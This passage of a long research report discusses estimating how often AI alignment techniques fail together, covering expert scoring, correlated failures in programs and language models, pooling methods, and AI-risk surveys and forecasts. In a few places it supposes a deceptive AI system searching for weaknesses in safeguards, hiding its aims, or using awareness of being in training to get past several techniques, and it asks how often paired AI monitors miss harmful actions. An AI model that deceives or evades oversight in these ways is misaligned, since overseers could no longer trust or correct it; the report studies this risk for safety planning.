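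Only one participant, expert F, had an accuracy score above 0.05, so the classical model would have given F all the weight in F's group of seven. F ranked sixth in that group at judging the real dependence and last at judging the invented dependence. The table compares F with three others.

| Expert | Accuracy score on single quantities | Weight within the group | Rank out of seven, real dependence | Rank out of seven, invented dependence |
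|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 0.71 | 100% | 6 | 7 |
| A | 0.014 | 93% | 5 | 6 |
| B | 0.0013 | 7% | 1 | 1 |
| G | 0.0006 | 0% | 1 | 2 |

The two skills look opposed in these four people, but not in the other ten. Ranking everyone by both scores gives correlations between about −0.3 and 0.2, depending on the group and the task. With seven people in a group, this is consistent with no relationship. These results therefore give an analyst no good reason to use accuracy scores to choose whose estimate of joint failure to trust.

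The participants were clearly better at judging the real dependence than the invented one, probably because the real one made physical sense. Expert G's answers were about as close to the true correlations as estimates from a sample of 300 observations would be. So some people can judge dependence well, at least for quantities they understand, but they could not be identified from their results on ordinary test questions.

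### The dependence calibration score

Morales-Nápoles and colleagues needed one number for how close an expert's table of correlations is to the true one. Comparing the two tables' determinants can miss large differences between them. A table's determinant is 1 when all the variables are independent and falls to 0 when one can be predicted perfectly from the others, but very different tables can have the same determinant. Morales Nápoles, in *Measuring Experts' performance in assessing dependence*, gives an example with three variables. One table has correlations of 0.91, 0.80 and 0.52, another has 0, 0 and −0.99, and both have a determinant of 0.023.

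They therefore used the Hellinger distance, which compares two probability distributions directly and runs from 0, if they are identical, to 1. If R is the true table of correlations, S is the expert's, and the normal copula applies, the dependence calibration score is:

η = (det R × det S)^¼ ÷ √det(½R + ½S)

score = 1 − √(1 − η)

With two variables, each determinant is 1 minus the square of the correlation. Suppose the true correlation between how badly A and B perform is 0.5, and an expert says 0. The determinants are then 0.75 and 1. The average of the two tables has a correlation of 0.25, so its determinant is 0.9375. Then η = 0.75^¼ ÷ √0.9375 = 0.961, the distance is √0.039 = 0.197, and the score is 0.80. The next table repeats this calculation for other answers and adds the joint failure probability each answer implies when A and B each fail with probability 0.2.

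| Expert's correlation | Implied joint failure probability | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.040 | 0.80 |
| 0.3 | 0.066 | 0.91 |
| 0.5 (correct) | 0.087 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 0.129 | 0.77 |

The expert who misses the dependence entirely scores slightly higher than the one who exaggerates it, although a developer would usually prefer the second mistake. The score also doesn't depend on how rare the failures are. If A and B each failed with probability 0.001, a correlation of 0.5 would make joint failure about fifty times as likely as under independence, but an expert who said the correlation was 0 would still score 0.80.

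If each technique either fails or doesn't, an analyst can compare the true and stated probabilities, pᵢ and qᵢ, across the four cells of the joint probability table. The distance between them is √(1 − Σ√(pᵢqᵢ)), and the expert's score is one minus that distance. For example, if A and B each fail in 20 cases out of 100 and fail together in 10, an expert who states the individual rates correctly scores 0.88 for saying they fail together in 4 cases and 0.67 for saying 20.

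Weighting experts by this score improved the combined estimate in all four of the experiment's comparisons. The smallest gain was from 0.74 to 0.76 and the largest was from 0.66 to 0.95. However, the analysts chose the weights and scored the result using the same correlations, which overstates the benefit of performance weighting for dependence, as it does for single quantities. Two of the four weighted estimates also came from a single expert.

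### Programs that fail on the same inputs

To score alignment experts in this way, an organiser would need cases where someone has counted joint failures. Software engineers have the oldest such counts. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports on 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Students at two American universities wrote the versions separately from one specification. Each version had to pass 200 tests before the researchers ran it on a million more.

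The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 gave correct results more than 99.9 per cent of the time. But two or more programs failed on the same test 1,255 times, compared with about 126 expected from their individual failure rates if failures were independent. On two tests, eight programs failed at once. Students having taken the same courses does not explain the shared failures, since every common fault in a preliminary analysis involved both universities. In one such fault, some programmers checked whether three points lie on a straight line by testing for an angle of 0 degrees, but forgot to test for 180.

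Knight and Leveson tested one small application. They concluded that multi-version systems may be less reliable than the independence assumption predicts, but not that multiple versions are useless.

Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI coding agents instead of students (*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, 2026). Of 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 tests. Two or more of these programs failed together on 429 of the million further tests, compared with 115 expected if they had failed independently. Many made the same mistake about circles, across all three programming languages and several agents.

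Redundancy still reduced failures. When Ron and colleagues let every possible trio of programs vote, the average number of failures fell from 387 to 131. The worst trio failed 419 times, compared with 10,469 for the worst single program. Voting removed the unusual mistakes but not the common one, since two or more programs in each language also failed together on 419 tests.

In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the benefit of voting is lost when programs fail together. They had twelve language models write programs for 224 problems. A vote among five programs raised the share of problems solved from 0.88 to 0.91, which is 44 per cent of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. With five programs from one model, the figure was 24 per cent. Rewording the prompt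 made almost no difference, which suggests that developers would gain little diversity by giving one model several different instructions.

### Shared errors among language models

Researchers have also compared the mistakes of language models directly, using measures that are easy to confuse with a joint failure probability. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, rather than how often both are wrong. On one set of four-choice questions, answered by 71 models, this happened 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with a third if the models had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. More accurate models agreed more, even when they came from different companies.

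If two models often choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong, that is evidence of common misconceptions, but it doesn't show how often both are wrong. If each model misses 20 per cent of questions, independently of the other, both are wrong on 4 per cent. They could still choose the same wrong answer in 60 per cent of those cases.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measure how much more two models agree than independent models of the same accuracy would, and divide this excess by its maximum possible value. Their measure counts agreement on right answers as well as wrong ones and uses the probability each model gives to each option. They too found that mistakes become more alike as models become more capable.

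Their other results concern two of Dung and Mai's seven techniques. AI judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after allowing for accuracy, which is a worry for RLAIF. In weak-to-strong generalization, the stronger model gained more when its weaker supervisor made different mistakes from its own. If models continue to become more alike, both techniques could get worse at the same time.

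Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, does measure joint failure. All 67 models gave a wrong answer to 17 of 330 competition mathematics questions, or 5.2 per cent. Chen also tried to predict this figure from how often pairs of models failed together. A Gaussian copula with a separate correlation for every pair predicted 2.3 per cent, and a Clayton copula predicted 2.6 per cent. As in the earlier comparison of models for ten techniques, the failure rates of pairs did not determine how often the whole group failed. Some questions seem to make every model fail, much as a shared cause does in the beta-factor model.

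Chen's first attempt was much further off because it confused correlation in yes/no failures with correlation in the underlying scores, as described earlier. Chen put the yes/no correlation of 0.53 into the copula instead of the correct value of 0.78, which gave a prediction of 0.16 per cent. There were also only seventeen events, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 8 per cent.

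The rate also depends on which event counts as failure. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), all fifteen models were wrong together on 1.6 per cent of questions. A majority vote was wrong on 15.7 per cent, and the best single model on 9.5 per cent.

### From shared errors to failing techniques

These figures don't estimate how often alignment techniques fail together. The programs and models in these studies are separate, and none is searching for weaknesses in the others, whereas A and B may act on the same neural network and face a deceptive system that is searching for weaknesses in them. The researchers could also count failures only because they were common enough to observe. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that at the very low failure rates required of life-critical software,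 no experiment can justify assuming that separately written versions fail independently.

The counts are more useful as test questions. Before a new set of results comes out, organisers could ask questions such as:

- Of the attack prompts that get past a developer's input filter, what percentage will also get past its output filter?
- Of the mathematics questions that the strongest model gets wrong, what percentage will the next three models all get wrong?
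- If two monitors from different companies watch the same AI agent, how many of the harmful actions that one misses will the other catch?

Questions about joint errors by today's models have the same form as the conditional questions about A and B. The results would soon reveal an expert who always repeats the marginal probability, as if the failures were independent. The organisers would need results with many joint failures, or they could not tell whether the expert's estimate or the observed count was wrong. They would also have to check the answer key, because a wrong entry makes every model look mistaken at once. Scores on these questions would show whether someone notices dependence in today's systems. Whether that skill carries over to catastrophic failures is as uncertain as it is for skill at estimating single quantities.

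### How averaging hides dependence

Once the experts have answered, the analyst usually wants a single joint probability, and the result depends on whether the analyst averages the experts' probabilities before or after multiplying. Suppose Maya thinks techniques A and B each fail with probability 0.05, Jonas thinks they each fail with probability 0.35, and both consider the failures independent. Maya's joint probability is 0.05² = 0.0025 and Jonas's is 0.35² = 0.1225, which average to 0.0625. Averaging their probabilities for each technique first gives 0.2² = 0.04.

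Maya gives techniques A and B a 0.05 chance of failing each, Jonas gives each 0.35, and both say the failures are independent. For someone who trusts them equally and thinks one of them is correct, the probability that both techniques fail is the average of the experts' joint probabilities, (0.0025 + 0.1225) / 2 = 0.0625. Averaging the marginal probabilities first and then multiplying gives 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, which is too low because A's failure is evidence that Jonas is right. That evidence raises his probability of being right from 0.5 to 0.875, so B's chance of failing becomes 0.875 × 0.35 + 0.125 × 0.05 = 0.3125. Averaging the two experts' conditional probabilities ignores this evidence and gives only 0.2.

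Disagreement between the experts has the same effect here as uncertainty about a shared failure rate. The variance of their estimates, 0.05 and 0.35, is 0.0225, which equals the gap between the product of the averaged marginals (0.04) and the average of the joint probabilities (0.0625). With ten techniques instead of two, the average of the joint probabilities is about 0.000014, which is 135 times the product of the averaged marginals.

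The higher figure isn't always right. Suppose Maya gives A 0.05 and B 0.35, and Jonas gives A 0.35 and B 0.05. Each now has a joint probability of 0.0175, so the average is also 0.0175, less than half the product of the averaged marginals. Averaging the joint probabilities makes the techniques look as if they tend to fail in different situations, though neither expert believes that. It also assumes that one expert is right about both techniques. If Maya knows more about A and Jonas knows more about B, it would be better to use Maya's probability for A and Jonas's for B, which gives 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025. So the analyst needs to know why the experts disagree. If Jonas is more pessimistic because he thinks alignment as a whole is harder, the 0.0625 makes sense.

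### Linear, logarithmic and input pooling

Averaging the experts' whole joint tables, cell by cell, is called linear pooling. Logarithmic pooling multiplies the experts' probabilities for each cell, takes the root (the square root for two equally weighted experts), and rescales the cells so that they add up to 1. An analyst can also pool the inputs of a model, such as the probability of each shared cause, and run the model once. Maya's and Jonas's original answers give three different results:

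| Method | A fails | A and B both fail | B fails, given that A fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pooling | 0.2 | 0.0625 | 0.3125 |
| Pooling inputs (the two marginals) | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.2 |
| Logarithmic pooling | 0.144 | 0.021 | 0.144 |

Under linear pooling, technique A's pooled failure probability is the average of the experts' probabilities, whether or not the analyst also asks about technique B. But the pooled distribution can make the failures of A and B dependent even when every expert considers them independent.

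Logarithmic pooling preserves independence if all the experts agree on it. If the experts later see the same test result and agree how strong it is as evidence, updating before or after pooling gives the same answer. But pooling can change a marginal that all the experts agree on. Suppose two experts each give A and B a failure probability of 0.2, but one calls the failures independent and the other says A and B always fail together. Logarithmic pooling puts A's failure probability at 0.11, because the second expert gave zero probability to A failing alone and the pool rules out any outcome that even one expert rules out.

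Pooling inputs keeps the model's structure, including which causes affect which techniques, but it can give results that no expert would accept. Suppose two experts agree that techniques A and B fail only if the system is deceptive, and that their failures are independent if it is. One expert puts the probability of deception at 0.1 and each technique's failure rate under deception at 0.9. The other puts them at 0.5 and 0.1. Their failure probabilities for A are then 0.09 and 0.05. Averaging the inputs gives a 0.3 probability of deception and a 0.5 failure rate, so A's failure probability becomes 0.15, which is higher than either expert's. The probability that both techniques fail becomes 0.075, while the average of the experts' own joint probabilities is 0.043.

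Morales-Nápoles and colleagues point out that a weighted average of valid correlation tables is always valid, though it may lose the conditional independence shown in a network diagram. Averaging the limits of experts' ranges can mislead. If one expert's 5th and 95th percentiles for a failure rate are 1 and 5 per cent and another's are 30 and 60, the averaged limits are 15.5 and 32.5 per cent, a range that both experts think very unlikely to contain the truth. Cooke and colleagues warn against this method and recommend averaging the distributions instead. They found that the error from averaging limits is larger with equal weights than with performance weights.

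For joint failure, it seems best to run the model separately for each expert, average the joint probabilities, and publish the individual results beside the average. Logarithmic pooling is harder to defend here because one expert who assigns zero probability to two techniques failing together could reduce the pooled probability to zero, whatever the other experts estimate.

### Experts who share their sources

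Eight experts who agree are less reassuring if they have all read the same three papers. Winkler showed in *Combining Probability Distributions from Dependent Information Sources* (1981) that the combined distribution can be quite sensitive to dependence between the sources. In the simplest case, n experts are equally accurate and every pair's errors have the same correlation, r. Their average is then as accurate as the average of this many independent experts:

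n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

With a correlation of 0.5, eight experts are worth 1.8 independent ones, and no number of them is worth more than 2. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, found more generally that the value of each further source can fall rapidly and that the total can level off well short of perfect information. Jacobs (1995), in *Methods for Combining Experts' Probability Assessments*, makes the same point by calculating how many independent experts a dependent group is worth, and suggests training experts so that their opinions depend less on one another, or building the dependence into the method of combining them.

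The effect of shared evidence on a combined estimate depends on the pooling method. Suppose three experts start with a failure probability of 0.2 for A, or odds of 1 to 4. Each then sees evidence that multiplies the odds by four, and ends at 0.5. The average is 0.5 whether they saw the same experiment or three different ones, but it is correct only if they saw the same one. Evidence from three different experiments should accumulate, raising the odds to 16 to 1, a probability of 0.94. Multiplicative rules, such as the one in *Combining Expert Judgments*, can accumulate separate evidence, but an analyst who applies one without checking for overlap would also get 0.94 from three experts who had read the same paper.

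Alignment is a small field whose researchers share employers, conferences and reading lists. Organisers could ask each expert to name the two or three results that most influenced each estimate. If six of eight experts name the same experiment, the analyst can judge roughly how much to discount their agreement, and the organisers can next recruit experts who rely on other evidence.

Adding AI models to the panel would help less than it seems, because their errors are highly correlated. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) examined forecasts by three models from different companies on 568 questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. By the formula above, the three models are worth about 1.2 independent forecasters, while three people would be worth between 1.9 and 2.5. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation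 of Small Language Models* (2026), the errors of fifteen models on rough numerical estimates had a correlation of about 0.65 by the more robust measures, so the fifteen together are worth about 1.5 independent models.

### Delphi, IDEA and SHELF

Analysts can apply a formula to the experts' original answers or let the experts respond to one another first. Statisticians have compared the two approaches since at least Winkler's *The Consensus of Subjective Probability Distributions* (1968). Three protocols for this exchange between experts are in common use.

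In Delphi, experts answer a questionnaire anonymously and without meeting. The organisers send everyone a summary of the answers and reasons, and the experts answer again, usually for two or three rounds. Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with a famous colleague or to change one's mind without embarrassment. But written summaries are a poor way for a specialist in debate to explain debate to a specialist in representation engineering.

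IDEA, described earlier, puts a group discussion between two private rounds of estimates. The discussion is supposed to settle what the question means and bring out evidence that only some experts know about.

SHELF, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, also starts with private judgements, but it ends with a single distribution that the group agrees on. The facilitator asks what a rational and impartial observer would believe after hearing the whole discussion. This avoids pooling formulas and the odd results they can give. The risk is that the group agrees only on a middle value. If Maya and Jonas compromise on a 0.2 chance of failure for each technique and still call the failures independent, the joint probability is 0.04, and their disagreement about how hard alignment is no longer raises it. To prevent this, the facilitator would have to get them to agree on a distribution for the shared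 failure rate.

Experiments with general-knowledge questions have found that discussion has mixed effects on accuracy. In some, people who saw one another's answers moved closer together without becoming more accurate. In others, the average of answers agreed in small groups was better than the average of individual answers. Both results are plausible, because discussion can improve each expert's accuracy while making their errors more alike. Suppose eight experts each have an average squared error of 1, and the correlation between their errors is 0.2. The squared error of their average is then 0.3. If discussion lowers each expert's squared error to 0.75 but raises the correlation to 0.6, the squared error of their average rises to 0.49.

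Discussion can probably improve judgements of dependence more than most other judgements, because specialists in different techniques may have to talk to each other to discover a cause that would make both fail. The organisers can keep much of this benefit and limit the harm by having the experts discuss mechanisms before anyone mentions a number. They should also keep the first-round answers. If the experts' joint probabilities ran from 0.01 to 0.15 before the discussion and from 0.05 to 0.07 after it, the organisers should be able to tell from the written reasons whether someone explained a shared cause or people just moved towards the middle.

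## How AI risk surveys and forecasting panels have asked

Researchers have asked thousands of people how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe, but seldom how one failure would change the probability of another. Respondents in the largest surveys give a single overall figure. Forecasters on newer panels estimate the risk under specified conditions, usually about how fast AI progresses, and one well-known estimate is the product of six conditional probabilities. None of these exercises weights experts' judgments by how well they answered test questions.

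### The AI Impacts surveys

The research group AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) describe the last and largest survey in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They emailed about 18,500 people who had recently published at six leading venues, offered each $50, and received 2,778 responses. Each respondent answered one of three questions, chosen at random, about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment".

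| What the respondents judged | Mean, 2022 | Mean, 2023 | Median, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause it | 15.7% | 16.2% | 5% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI causes it | 20.5% | 19.4% | 10% |
| Future AI advances cause it within 100 years | not asked | 14.4% | 5% |

The means are two to three times the medians because a minority of respondents gave very high figures. A survey that reports means can therefore seem to contradict one that reports medians, even if respondents answered both the same way.

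Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause extinction, so extinction from loss of control can't be more probable than extinction from AI advances in general. Yet the people who were asked about control gave higher answers in both years. In 2023 the means differed by 3.2 percentage points, which chance alone would produce less than one time in a hundred. Tversky and Kahneman found the same mistake among forecasters in Istanbul, who gave higher estimates when an invasion of Poland was added to the event they were judging.

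Grace and colleagues also asked the same respondents to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, and to divide 100 per cent among outcomes from extremely good to extremely bad. Extremely bad outcomes, such as extinction, got 9 per cent on average. This is less than the averages for the three direct questions, although assuming such powerful AI should, if anything, raise the risk. The format may explain the difference, because people dividing probability among many outcomes may leave less for the worst one. Similarly, asking an expert to fill in all four cells of the joint probability table for A and B might give a lower joint failure probability than asking about joint failure alone.

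Other changes of wording had larger effects. Respondents asked for the year by which such machines would have an even chance of being feasible put it 17 years away, while those asked for probabilities at fixed years implied 34 years. Asking about automating all occupations instead of all tasks moved the combined forecast from 2047 to 2116. Grace and colleagues also cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how they were asked. The estimates were much lower when the graduates first saw example odds of improbable events.

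The choice of respondents also matters. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put a version of the general extinction question to the audience of an event at Harvard. The mean answer was 50.5 per cent, and the median fell in the range from 40 to 60 per cent. The audience had chosen to attend, but the question was also worded differently, offered ranges instead of a blank space, and was asked more than two years later, so it is impossible to tell how much each difference contributed.

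AI researchers may also know little about the techniques in question. Another survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), found that many AI experts had limited exposure to core ideas in AI safety. Such experts can have a reasonable view of overall AI risk without being able to estimate how likely debate is to fail if RLHF has failed.

### A tournament with checkable questions

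From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. According to a post Hadshar wrote with the institute, 169 superforecasters and subject experts went through four stages of forecasting and discussion. The tournament rewarded both accurate predictions and persuasive explanations.

In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger explains that the organisers asked separately about extinction and about lesser catastrophes. Even after months of argument, the median expert put the probability that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at about 3 per cent, while the median superforecaster put it at about 0.4 per cent.

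The organisers also asked questions that would resolve within a few years, so that they could score everyone's accuracy. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups did about equally well overall on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. These scores give an analyst no reason to prefer either the 3 per cent or the 0.4 per cent estimate.

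If forecasters were scored only on AI progress, the experts would do better than the superforecasters. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters underestimated progress most, while AI experts came closer but still underestimated it. In the 2023 survey, the combined forecast gave AI an even chance of being able to solve problems such as the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics within 27 years, but it took only three. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, adds that in the summer of 2026 top forecasters still gave only a 5 per cent chance that AI would solve one that year.

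These misses would be a poor basis for weighting experts on joint failure, because the weights would favor people who expected rapid progress, who may be no better at judging whether alignment techniques fail together. The misses do matter for estimates that depend on when a capability jump occurs.

### Conditional questions about early signs

The Forecasting Research Institute has also looked for near-term events that would change people's minds about long-term risk. Its *Conditional Trees* describes a method in which experts build simplified Bayesian networks from forecasting questions. The researchers interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters and drew up 75 questions. Eight superforecasters then gave conditional forecasts, which showed how much each answer would change their probability of extinction from AI by 2100. Among questions that resolve in 2030, those from the interviews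 were on average nine times as informative as the popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms.

The Metaculus series *Conditional Trees* (2024) opened part of this exercise to the public. For each of the four most informative signs, forecasters estimate the probability that AI will reduce the human population below 5,000 before 2100, both if the sign appears and if it doesn't.

The same form of question could reveal dependence between alignment techniques. Suppose an expert gives a probability of 0.25 that, before 2030, an outside evaluator will catch a widely used model hiding its aims. The expert thinks that techniques A and B would each fail with probability 0.5 if this happens and 0.1 if it doesn't. These are the numbers from the earlier example of easy and hard alignment, so the joint failure probability is again 0.07 if nothing else links the failures. Unlike in that example,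 everyone would find out in 2030 whether the event had happened, and the expert's joint probability would become 0.25 or 0.01.

Early evidence may do little to reduce deep disagreements. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, 22 participants looked together for questions whose answers would bring their views closer. The concerned group put the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 per cent, and the sceptical group at 0.12 per cent. One of the best questions they found, which resolves by 2030, would narrow the gap by only about one percentage point on average. A panel on joint failure could end up just as divided, which is another reason to publish the individual results.

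### Forecasts under stated scenarios

Since 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute has run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys experts, superforecasters and the public about once a month. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the ninth wave, from May and June 2026. The panel estimated the probability of a catastrophe caused by AI in which more than a tenth of the people alive die within five years. Panelists were asked for estimates assuming slow AI progress, in which AI remains a capable assistant, and assuming rapid progress, in which AI matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives the panel's estimates without assuming either rate of progress.

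| Median expert's probability | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| No condition | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| If progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

A coherent person's unconditional probability is the average of their conditional probabilities, weighted by how likely they think each scenario is. The table's middle row lies between the other two, as expected, but medians need not follow this rule exactly because each cell's median may come from a different expert.

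In one calculation, the institute avoided this problem by dividing each respondent's probability of an AI catastrophe by that person's probability of a catastrophe from any cause before taking the median. The median expert attributed about 67 per cent of the total risk to AI if progress is rapid and about 30 per cent if it is slow. An analyst can do the same for joint failure by dividing each expert's joint probability by the product of that expert's marginal probabilities before summarising the panel.

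Combining the scenarios into one estimate requires their probabilities, which organisers can easily misreport, as happened with an early LEAP question. *Introducing LEAP* stated that the average expert gave rapid progress by 2030 a 23 per cent chance and slow progress a 28 per cent chance. But the survey behind *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) had asked what percentage of panellists would say, at the end of 2030, that each scenario best matched what had happened. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* objects to treating these shares as probabilities. Even an expert who is sure that progress will end up on the border between slow and moderate might expect the panel to split evenly between the two. The institute later corrected its description.

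Faster progress also doesn't necessarily cause the difference between the rows. As Alexander explains, a conditional forecast can reflect a common cause. For example, rapid progress might coincide with an arms race between countries, which would be dangerous in its own right.

The same distinction matters when a developer decides whether to add a technique. An expert might think catastrophe is less likely at companies that use debate, but part of the reason may be that careful companies choose debate, and a careless company would not get that benefit by adopting it. To calculate a joint failure probability, an analyst needs to know how likely B is to fail given that A has failed, whereas a developer choosing between B and C needs to know what would happen if it added each of them to the same system.

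LEAP's tenth wave, run in June and July 2026, asked experts to forecast possible benefits of AI under different scenarios for AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that the median expert expects tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to kill 1.65 million people in 2050 if progress is slow and 500,000 if it is rapid.

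The institute now asks AI models similar questions. Its Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO) takes the unweighted median of forecasts from four leading models. In September 2026, the median probability of an AI catastrophe was 0.47 per cent by 2030 and 6 per cent by 2050. The four forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5 to 7.5 per cent. The models also give forecasts conditional on how capable the best AI system will be six months later. The probability of catastrophe by 2030 was 1.42 times as high if that capability reached the 75th percentile of each model's own forecast.

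AI models could answer questions about all 127 combinations of seven techniques, which would exhaust any expert. But Alexander reports that when the institute tested AI forecasters about a year earlier, they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The researchers Alexander spoke to expected gradual improvement, but thought the models were still worse than the best human forecasters at conditional questions.

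### The 2026 Delphi study

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked experts to rate 24 risks separately. They recruited 272 experts from 37 countries for a three-round Delphi study between September and November 2025, and 214 completed all three rounds. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 experts rated each one.

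For each risk, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The highest level, catastrophic, included outcomes such as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or civil rights. The experts did this first assuming that organisations and governments continue as they are, and then assuming that they make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risks. Saeri and colleagues averaged the answers with equal weights and did not use test questions.

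| Risk | Catastrophe, current practices | Catastrophe, pragmatic efforts |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| AI misalignment | about 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |

Under current practices, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10 per cent probability of catastrophe. In a footnote, Saeri and colleagues warn against concluding that at least one catastrophe is highly probable, because they did not ask about combinations and the outcomes are probably correlated. If the 18 risks each had a probability of exactly 10 per cent and were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85 per cent. With the survey's actual figures and as much overlap as possible, the chance could be as low as 21.5 per cent, the highest figure for any single risk. Some overlap is certain, because an AI system that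 helps someone make a biological weapon belongs under both dangerous capabilities and weapons.

Assuming independence would exaggerate the overall danger in the Delphi study, because positive dependence lowers the probability that at least one of several events happens. However, positive dependence raises the probability that every technique in a stack fails.

The study comes closest to asking about safeguards in its scenario with pragmatic efforts. Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the scenario's description short and acknowledge that experts may have imagined different sets of policies. The fall in the misalignment figure from about 17 to 9 per cent therefore can't be credited to any one measure. It also doesn't show whether the experts expected the measures to work independently.

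The Delphi figures are high compared with LEAP's. LEAP's median expert gave a 62 per cent chance that, by 2050, AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does 100 billion dollars of damage, and a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it happens, comes by 2031. Multiplying these gives roughly 15 per cent by 2031. The Delphi panel gave dangerous capabilities alone 21.5 per cent by 2030, even though its threshold for deaths was a million instead of 50. Some of the difference probably comes from the Delphi study's use of means instead of medians and its inclusion of harms such as the collapse of democracy. Saeri and colleagues also note that people who volunteer for surveys on AI risk may be more worried than other experts.

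### Carlsmith's chain of premises

The best-known estimate to use a chain of conditional probabilities comes from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). The paper divides one route to catastrophe by 2070 into six premises and assigns each a probability, given that all the earlier ones are true.

| Premise | Probability, given the earlier premises | Product so far |
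|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build highly capable AI systems that plan and understand their situation | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that people would still want to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some misaligned systems seek power in ways that do enormous damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
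| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith first published the estimate of about 5 per cent in 2021 and raised it to more than 10 per cent in 2022. Modest changes to the probabilities of several premises can produce an increase of this size. Raising each of the first five probabilities by 15 per cent of its value, for example from 40 per cent to 46 per cent, doubles the product.

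The third premise comes closest to a joint failure probability for alignment techniques. It concerns how hard alignment is after developers have tried everything they have, so its single figure of 40 per cent covers RLHF, debate and every other technique, including ones nobody has invented, without separating their contributions. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) divides the argument somewhat differently. One of its separate claims is that some AI systems will know whether they are in training or in use. That knowledge is a possible shared cause of failure because it could help a system get past several techniques at once.

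Outside reviewers who assigned their own probabilities to the premises reached overall estimates ranging from less than 0.001 per cent to more than 75 per cent. When estimates vary this much, the result depends heavily on whether an analyst averages or multiplies first. If one reviewer gives all six premises 0.9 and another gives them all 0.3, their products are 0.53 and 0.0007, which average to 0.27. Averaging the two reviewers' answers to each premise first gives 0.6 for each premise and a product of 0.047. Maya and Jonas's estimates for A and B showed the same effect, but it is much stronger with six stages than with two.

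### The dispute over multiplying stages

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, objects that such estimates can commit what he calls the multiple-stage fallacy, in which someone divides an event into many stages, gives each a moderate probability, and multiplies them into a reassuringly small number. He thinks people who do this tend to judge later stages without fully imagining that the earlier ones have happened, avoid probabilities close to 1, and forget that the event could happen without some of the stages. Small errors compound quickly. If the right probability for each of six stages is 0.9, an expert who cautiously says 0.8 each time gets a product of 0.26 instead of 0.53.

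Defenders reply that the multiplication itself is correct, since the probability that all the stages happen must equal the product of the conditional probabilities. The format doesn't force a low answer either, since some reviewers ended above 75 per cent. Bar-Hillel's participants overestimated the probability of joint events when asked about them directly, so when a person's chain gives 5 per cent and their intuitive estimate is 15, the intuitive estimate could be the mistake. Carlsmith openly describes the exercise as putting subjective probabilities on imprecise claims within a multi-step argument.

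The direction of the bias also depends on whether the chain ends in catastrophe or survival. In Carlsmith's argument, every stage is a step toward catastrophe, so underestimating the probability of each stage understates the risk. If someone instead listed six things that must all go right for humanity to survive, underestimating their probabilities would overstate the risk.

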